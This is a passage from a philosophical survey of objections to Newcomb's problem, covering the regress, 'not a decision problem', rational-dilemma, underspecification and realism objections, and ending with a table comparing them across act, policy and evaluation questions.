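Maitzen and Wilson think nothing settles the answer, because nobody can understand the problem in the first place. They consider three descriptions of the agent's circumstances:

- **C1:** She faces the two boxes, but has no belief that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction.
- **C2:** She faces the two boxes and believes that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes she will take.
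- **C3:** She faces the two boxes and believes that the predictor has made a prediction of two boxes.

C1 and C3 can't be Newcomb's problem, because, as noted earlier, she should obviously take both boxes in either case.

That leaves C2, which ends with the words "how many boxes she will take". Maitzen and Wilson ask in which circumstances she will take them. The answer has to be circumstances in which she believes the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take. But this answer ends with the same words, so they can ask again, and so on forever. A full description of the circumstances would be infinitely long, and they conclude that nobody could understand it.

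One could answer that the prediction is about what she will do in *these* circumstances, the ones she is in. Maitzen and Wilson reject this answer because it doesn't say what the circumstances are. But people can refer to a situation without describing it completely. Suppose a radio station forecasts heavy traffic for Saturday morning. Some of Saturday's drivers will have heard the forecast and changed their plans, and a good forecaster has to allow for them. Listeners still know what the forecast is about, without having to spell out that it concerns drivers who have heard a forecast about drivers who have heard a forecast, and so on.

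Similarly, the predictor forecasts which boxes a particular woman will carry out of a particular room. Her belief about the forecast may affect her choice, which could make the forecast difficult but not unintelligible. Someone could build the facility that Neal describes from a short list of instructions: examine each visitor, make a forecast, fill the boxes, and give the visitor time to think in another room.

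Maitzen and Wilson also claim that C2 is the same as C3 unless "how many boxes she will take" is short for a longer phrase. This seems wrong. Someone can believe that a sealed envelope contains the name of Australia's capital without believing that it contains the word "Canberra". The agent can likewise believe that the predictor foresaw her choice without believing that it foresaw two-boxing. If two-boxing were obviously right, she would quickly infer the second belief from the first, since Maitzen and Wilson assume that she draws every obvious inference. But they agree that two-boxing isn't obviously right, so she can be in C2 while she is undecided.

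They find a similar regress in the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet only once. In their view, a rational player cooperates only if she believes that her opponent will, so her payoff depends on whether he believes that she believes that he believes, and so on. They conclude that nobody understands this game either. The repeated game avoids this regress because a player can follow Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round without assuming anything about the opponent and then copies the opponent's previous move.

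This looks more like a reason to doubt the argument than a discovery about the prisoner's dilemma. Four pairs of payoffs and the rule that neither player sees the other's move are enough to define the game, so the definition doesn't need to include what the players believe about each other. Maitzen and Wilson also admit that common knowledge generates its own regress, and that this regress may not make the game incomprehensible. They therefore need to explain why their regress is worse.

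### Jeffrey's impossible staircase

Richard Jeffrey eventually decided that Newcomb's problem wasn't a decision problem. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, quotes Jeffrey comparing such problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of an impossible staircase, in which each step looks possible but the stairs climb continuously and arrive back where they started.

Jeffrey (1999), in *Decision*, had already complained that the problem gives the agent too much information. With M again for the proposition that the million is in the opaque box, let

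- p = Pr(M | one-boxing)
- p′ = Pr(M | two-boxing)
- q = Pr(one-boxing | M)

These three numbers fix how likely she is to take one box:

Pr(one-boxing) / Pr(two-boxing) = qp′ / ((1 − q)p).

For example, if p is 0.99, p′ is 0.01 and q is 0.99, the ratio is 1, so she has to consider herself equally likely to take one box or two. Jeffrey thought that an agent making a decision must be able to change these odds by deliberating.

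But Newcomb's problem doesn't have to specify q. The usual descriptions give only the predictor's accuracy for people who make each choice, which fixes p and p′. If she thinks she has a 10% chance of taking one box, q is about 0.92, and if she thinks the chance is 1%, q is 0.5. Jeffrey himself acknowledged that the formula fixes the odds only if all the values on the right are fixed, and that q would normally vary.

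He had another reason, which is harder to answer. He proposed that an agent treats an act as promoting a result when she keeps the probability of the result given the act constant while the probability of the act changes. By this test, an agent whose p and p′ stay constant while she makes up her mind is treating one-boxing as a way of getting the million. If she thinks of her choice as only a symptom of what the predictor saw, these probabilities should change as she learns about herself.

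Jeffrey illustrated this with Eells's example of a smoking gene, a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously. Suppose a smoker thinks she has a 30% chance of carrying the bad form of the gene. Of those who carry it, 90% smoke and 20% get cancer, independently of each other. Of those who don't, 50% smoke and 1% get cancer, again independently. Her probability of cancer is 9.3% if she continues smoking and 2.5% if she quits, and on Jeffrey's scale of value quitting is ahead by 1.8. But if she knew which form she carried, her probability of cancer would be the same whether or not she quit. Continuing would be ahead by 4.2 if she carried the bad form and by 4.96 if she didn't.

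So Newcomb's problem seems to require p and p′ to stay constant, as they would if her choice promoted the million, while also stipulating that her choice does not promote it. This is perhaps the best reason to compare the problem to Escher's staircase.

Jeffrey's test is the weak point. If someone glimpses a thermometer in poor light and becomes more confident that it reads 30 degrees, her probability that the room is hot, given that reading, stays the same. Yet she doesn't think that the reading heats the room. An agent facing the boxes is deciding rather than observing, and Jeffrey could appeal to that difference. But an agent who knows that the predictor studied how she thinks can treat each step of her deliberation as a sign of what it found. Her probability for the million then rises and falls with her probability of one-boxing, and p and p′ can stay constant even though her choice has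 no influence on the box.

James Joyce answers Jeffrey differently, arguing that an agent who regards herself as free doesn't have to match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand. Even if the statistics imply that she is equally likely to take one box or both, she can decide to take both and become confident that she will, because her decision is a good reason for this belief. If Joyce is right about self-prediction, this answers the complaint about too much information.

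Joyce's definition of the problem also leaves room for a decision. Gallow reports that Joyce's agent is certain she will perform an act if and only if her brain was in a matching state earlier, and that the forecast is correlated with that state. Neal sees in Joyce's conditions a counterpart to his own rule that the agent is free to reconsider. She can do so even though whatever she then decides will match the earlier state.

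Reuben Stern, another contributor to the collection that Gallow reviewed, thinks that an agent's choice is unpredictable to the extent that norms of practical rationality apply to her. If so, there is a new reason to doubt that a rational agent can face an accurate predictor. Gallow replies that EDT's advice depends on whether she is predictable but CDT's doesn't, so a causal theorist can tell her what to do in either case. Stern's claim is also doubtful in itself. A teacher can predict that a good student will add two numbers correctly, but the rules of arithmetic still apply to the student.

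### A game against oneself

Slezak agrees with Jeffrey that there is no right choice, but he rejects Maitzen and Wilson's explanation because he finds the circularity intelligible. In his view, the agent is playing a prisoner's dilemma against herself, with the same payoffs as one between exact duplicates, and the predictor only reflects her own decision. To work out what the predictor did, she has to work out what it expected her to do, which is what she was trying to decide.

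Slezak turns this into a contradiction that resembles the Liar paradox. If the agent chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts whatever she chooses, then she chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses.

But Newcomb's problem doesn't require the agent to choose the opposite of what was predicted. A two-boxer who expects an empty box still takes both boxes, so the forecast is correct. Slezak's contradiction does arise if the boxes are transparent and the agent would take both if she saw the million but only one if she saw an empty box. In the original problem the choice and the forecast agree, so a closer comparison is with "This sentence is true", which is consistent whether it is true or false. Nothing seems to determine whether that sentence is true, but an agent's beliefs and habits of thought can determine her choice, and a predictor can study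 them beforehand.

Slezak also objects to explaining the predictor's success by a common cause. If the predictor examines a brain state from before the decision, the agent might still change her mind, and if the relevant state is the decision itself, it comes too late to influence what is in the boxes. The first possibility doesn't seem to be a problem for the common-cause explanation, since the predictor in Slezak's own version is right only 95% of the time, and changes of mind could account for the other 5%.

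He proposes simulating the predictor with electrodes that detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a conscious decision. Neal considers a later version of this proposal and calls the interval ridiculous, because the agent needs time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes.

### Two requirements at once

Graham Priest argued in 2002 that Newcomb's problem is a rational dilemma. He accepts both the usual argument for taking one box and the dominance argument for taking two, so he thinks rationality requires each act. Since the agent can't do both, she will be irrational whatever she does. Terence Horgan defended one-boxing for years before he too came to think that two genuine principles of practical rationality conflict in this problem.

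On Priest's view, everyone who faces the predictor chooses irrationally. This resembles the conclusion of the six-premise argument, but that argument assumes that one act is rational and concludes that a rational agent has no alternative to it. Priest denies that there is a single rational act and allows the agent two open options. Her irrationality comes from the situation rather than her character, since even someone who had never made a mistake before could not avoid one here. The reply that irrationality need only be possible doesn't help against Priest, because if "ideally rational" means always doing everything that rationality requires, nobody could face the predictor and remain ideally rational.

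Maitzen and Wilson list Hubin and Ross among the philosophers who think an infallible predictor creates a special problem of this kind. If this reading is right, Hubin and Ross's article on the perfect predictor is closer to Priest's position than to the six-premise argument.

Both one-boxers and two-boxers can reply that one of the two requirements isn't genuine. The same two kinds of argument conflict in Nozick's example of a son whose choice of career may be a sign that he has a fatal gene. Hardly anyone thinks he is required both to study and to play baseball. Most people conclude that it is a mistake to argue that he should avoid studying because it is a sign of the gene. Priest therefore has to explain why both kinds of argument succeed in Newcomb's problem. He might say that an infallible predictor guarantees the link between choice and money, whereas the gene only makes scholarly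 behaviour more likely. A causal theorist would still deny that a guaranteed sign is a reason to act.

Even in a true dilemma, the agent has to choose, and she might ask which requirement is worse to violate. By CDT's standard, taking one box wastes $1,000. By EDT's standard, taking both boxes gives up $979,000 if the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who gives some weight to both standards might therefore take one box, although this assumes that losses under the two standards can be compared.

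### Missing details

Other critics, including Isaac Levi in 1975, think the problem would have an answer if it were fully described. As Neal explains, Levi took the predictor's high accuracy to mean only that a forecast is very likely to be correct, which leaves open how accurate the predictor is about people who make each choice.

Levi is right that the predictor's overall accuracy doesn't determine what EDT recommends, which is why Neal specifies the accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers separately. In the earlier example of a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone, 99% of the forecasts are correct but nobody finds the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that 990 of a thousand visitors take both boxes and ten take one, and that the predictor is right about all the one-boxers and wrong about ten of the two-boxers. The overall accuracy is still 99%, but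 under EDT one-boxing is now worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $11,100, so EDT recommends taking one box.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. (Benford, who worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb himself would have taken one box, and asked why anyone would fight a God-like being.) Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's forecast. There are two ways to break down their joint probability:

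- P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y). The predictor sets the first factor, its accuracy given each choice, and the agent sets the second. Against a perfect predictor, she does best by taking one box and getting $1,000,000.
- P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g). The agent sets the first factor and makes it the same whatever the forecast was, and the predictor sets the second. She does best by taking both boxes, which is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability that it forecast one-boxing.

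Wolpert and Benford prove that the predictor and the agent can't have all of these powers at once. For example, suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and the agent takes one box with probability one half. When the predictor has forecast one-boxing, she takes one box 90% of the time. In the second game that figure would have to be 50%. The conflict arises whenever the predictor is right more than half the time. Wolpert and Benford therefore regard the predictor's exact accuracy as irrelevant, and ask for a description that makes clear which game the agent is playing.

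Neal objects that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, because in that game the agent's choice is statistically independent of the forecast. A two-boxer doesn't have to believe the two are independent. Causal decision theory requires only that the choice has no influence on the forecast, and they can still be strongly correlated.

Wolpert and Benford consider it an advantage that they don't need a definition of causation, and they say their analysis is unchanged if the algorithm produces its "prediction" after the choice. A causal theorist will see this as a weakness, because she would still take both boxes if the later prediction came from a scan made before the choice, but only one if it came from watching the choice.

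J. L. Mackie thought that any explanation of the predictor's reliability would make the problem incoherent. Neal agrees that the explanation matters, but he thinks that the problem has an answer once the explanation is specified. In his realistic versions, the predictor uses present-day technology and ordinary statistical patterns. Its predictions are far from perfect but accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and Neal argues that the rational choice is to take both boxes. He thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which holds that consciousness depends on how a mind works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it was a simulation. CDT and EDT would then both recommend taking one box, for the reason given earlier for transparent boxes. If the predictor runs several unreliable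 simulations, choosing at random may be best.

So Neal is not a no-boxer, although he agrees with no-boxers that the usual description leaves out something important. A critic could doubt that nearly perfect prediction requires simulation. The simulated version also differs from Nozick's, as Neal anticipates someone might object, because an agent who might be the simulation might be determining what goes into the box. Someone who insists that the choice in Nozick's problem doesn't affect the contents can therefore accept Neal's reasoning and still take both boxes there.

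Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, thinks that both the problems and the theories are underspecified. He complains that Joyce has declared CDT right about Newcomb's problem, and Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares have declared EDT right, without defining what it means for a decision theory to perform well. He also thinks decision theorists often fail to distinguish an agent's beliefs about the world from the world itself. His own models are systems of equations that represent what causes what, with one variable for the agent's beliefs and another for the decision theory she follows.

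Sjölander proposes to measure a theory by the results of imposing it on a whole population, perhaps through education. He shows that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is what he calls personal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act that she believes would maximize her own utility.

In Newcomb's problem, such a measure must specify when the education happens, for the same reason that Greene's two tests had different winners. One-boxing does better if the education comes before the predictor examines anyone, and two-boxing does better if it comes after the predictor has filled the boxes. A precise definition of good performance would make clear which result someone has in mind, but one-boxers and two-boxers would then disagree about which definition to use.

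### Whether anyone ever faces the problem

José Luis Bermúdez (2018) thinks none of the real-life cases philosophers have proposed is a Newcomb problem, because EDT and CDT agree in all of them once the agent takes account of what she knows about herself. He also sees little point in inventing ever stranger explanations of a mysterious predictor's powers. In a passage Neal quotes, he challenges his opponents to describe a decision in full and explain how a rational person could have the conditional probabilities the problem requires. Neal offers his own realistic versions of the problem as an answer.

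In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a chapter of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that someone faces Newcomb's problem as long as she believes that somebody has predicted her choice, even if nobody has. He describes how she might rationally come to believe this. She has swallowed a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter shows her an opaque box and a transparent box with $10 in it, and tells her that whatever she takes will go to her favourite charity. The experimenter says that she took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday, and that he has put $1,000 in the opaque box if she took only that box then. She has seen him make correct forecasts about other people, though they may have been paid actors.

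Schwarz thinks that many people would give a probability above 0.8 to the experimenter's story. Suppose she gives it exactly 0.8, expects to repeat yesterday's choice nine times in ten, and thinks the opaque box is empty if he is lying. By EDT's calculation:

- One-boxing: 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000 = $720
- Two-boxing: 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 = $90

CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the charity gets $10 more that way whatever the opaque box contains. The two theories therefore disagree even if the experimenter made everything up. Gallow makes a similar point about Calvinists, who believe that God decided long ago who will go to heaven and that resisting temptation is a sign of having been chosen. They still have to decide whether to resist temptation, even if their theology is wrong.

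Schwarz's example also helps against the regress, because the experimenter's speech is short and easy to understand. He doesn't have to recite the speech within itself to say that she heard the same one yesterday.

Bermúdez could answer that the woman will notice which way she is leaning, infer what she did yesterday, and learn nothing more from her choice. Huttegger and others have tried to make this kind of answer precise. Schwarz objects to a similar argument about smoking, because smoking is still news to someone who is only fairly confident that she will smoke. It stops being news once she is certain, but by then she has made up her mind. This suggests that EDT and CDT can also disagree about the boxes while the woman still needs advice.

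Schwarz and Bermúdez also disagree about how well an agent has to know herself. Bermúdez requires her to know her own probabilities and values, because he thinks the conflict between the theories has to be apparent to her. Schwarz thinks decision theory only requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, which she could do without knowing what they are. Schwarz seems right about what makes a choice rational, but Bermúdez's requirement is more plausible for an agent who wants to reason her way to an answer.

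A decision theory can give bad advice about a situation that never occurs, so Bermúdez's objection mostly concerns how much the problem matters. Schwarz thinks it is enough to understand clearly what the situation would involve.

### Three questions about the agent

People who ask what it is rational to do in Newcomb's problem may be asking which act is rational once the predictor has filled the boxes. They may instead be asking which policy it is good to have before the predictor examines anyone, or how an observer should judge the agent afterwards. The objections affect these questions differently:

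| If this objection succeeds | Which act is rational? | Which policy is it good to have? | How should an observer judge her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can understand the circumstances** | No answer | No answer | The observer can't understand what she faced either |
| **It isn't a decision problem** | No answer | One-boxing, if the predictor detects policies | By how she prepared, since she made no decision |
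| **Rationality requires both acts** | Neither act is fully rational | One-boxing, if the predictor detects policies | She violated a requirement but couldn't have avoided it |
| **The description leaves out details** | Depends on the details | Depends on what the predictor responds to | By what she believed about the details |
| **No real person faces it** | Has an answer in the imagined case | Has an answer in the imagined case | Only imagined agents to judge |

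Most of the objections don't apply to the policy question, because it is an ordinary causal question. Even causal theorists recommend becoming a one-boxer in advance if the predictor will detect it. Jeffrey's worry doesn't arise, because the policy does help bring about the million, and Priest's two requirements don't conflict until the boxes are full. But becoming a one-boxer only helps if the predictor responds to the policy, and it won't if it bases its forecast on nationality or forecasts two-boxing for everyone.

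In Schwarz's example, the policy question and the act question can have different answers for another reason. If the experimenter is lying and has never put money in the opaque box, a policy of one-boxing would have cost the charity $10 and gained it nothing. But the woman believes his story, so by EDT's standard it is still rational for her to take one box.

An observer who knows about the lie shouldn't call her irrational for losing the $10, since she had good reason to believe the story. If he accepted CDT, he could call her choice irrational, because she left $10 behind while believing that it had no influence on the opaque box. He would need to know more about her to call her an irrational person. Her winnings wouldn't show whether she was one, since winnings also depend on whether someone meets a liar or a predictor who rewards bad reasoning.
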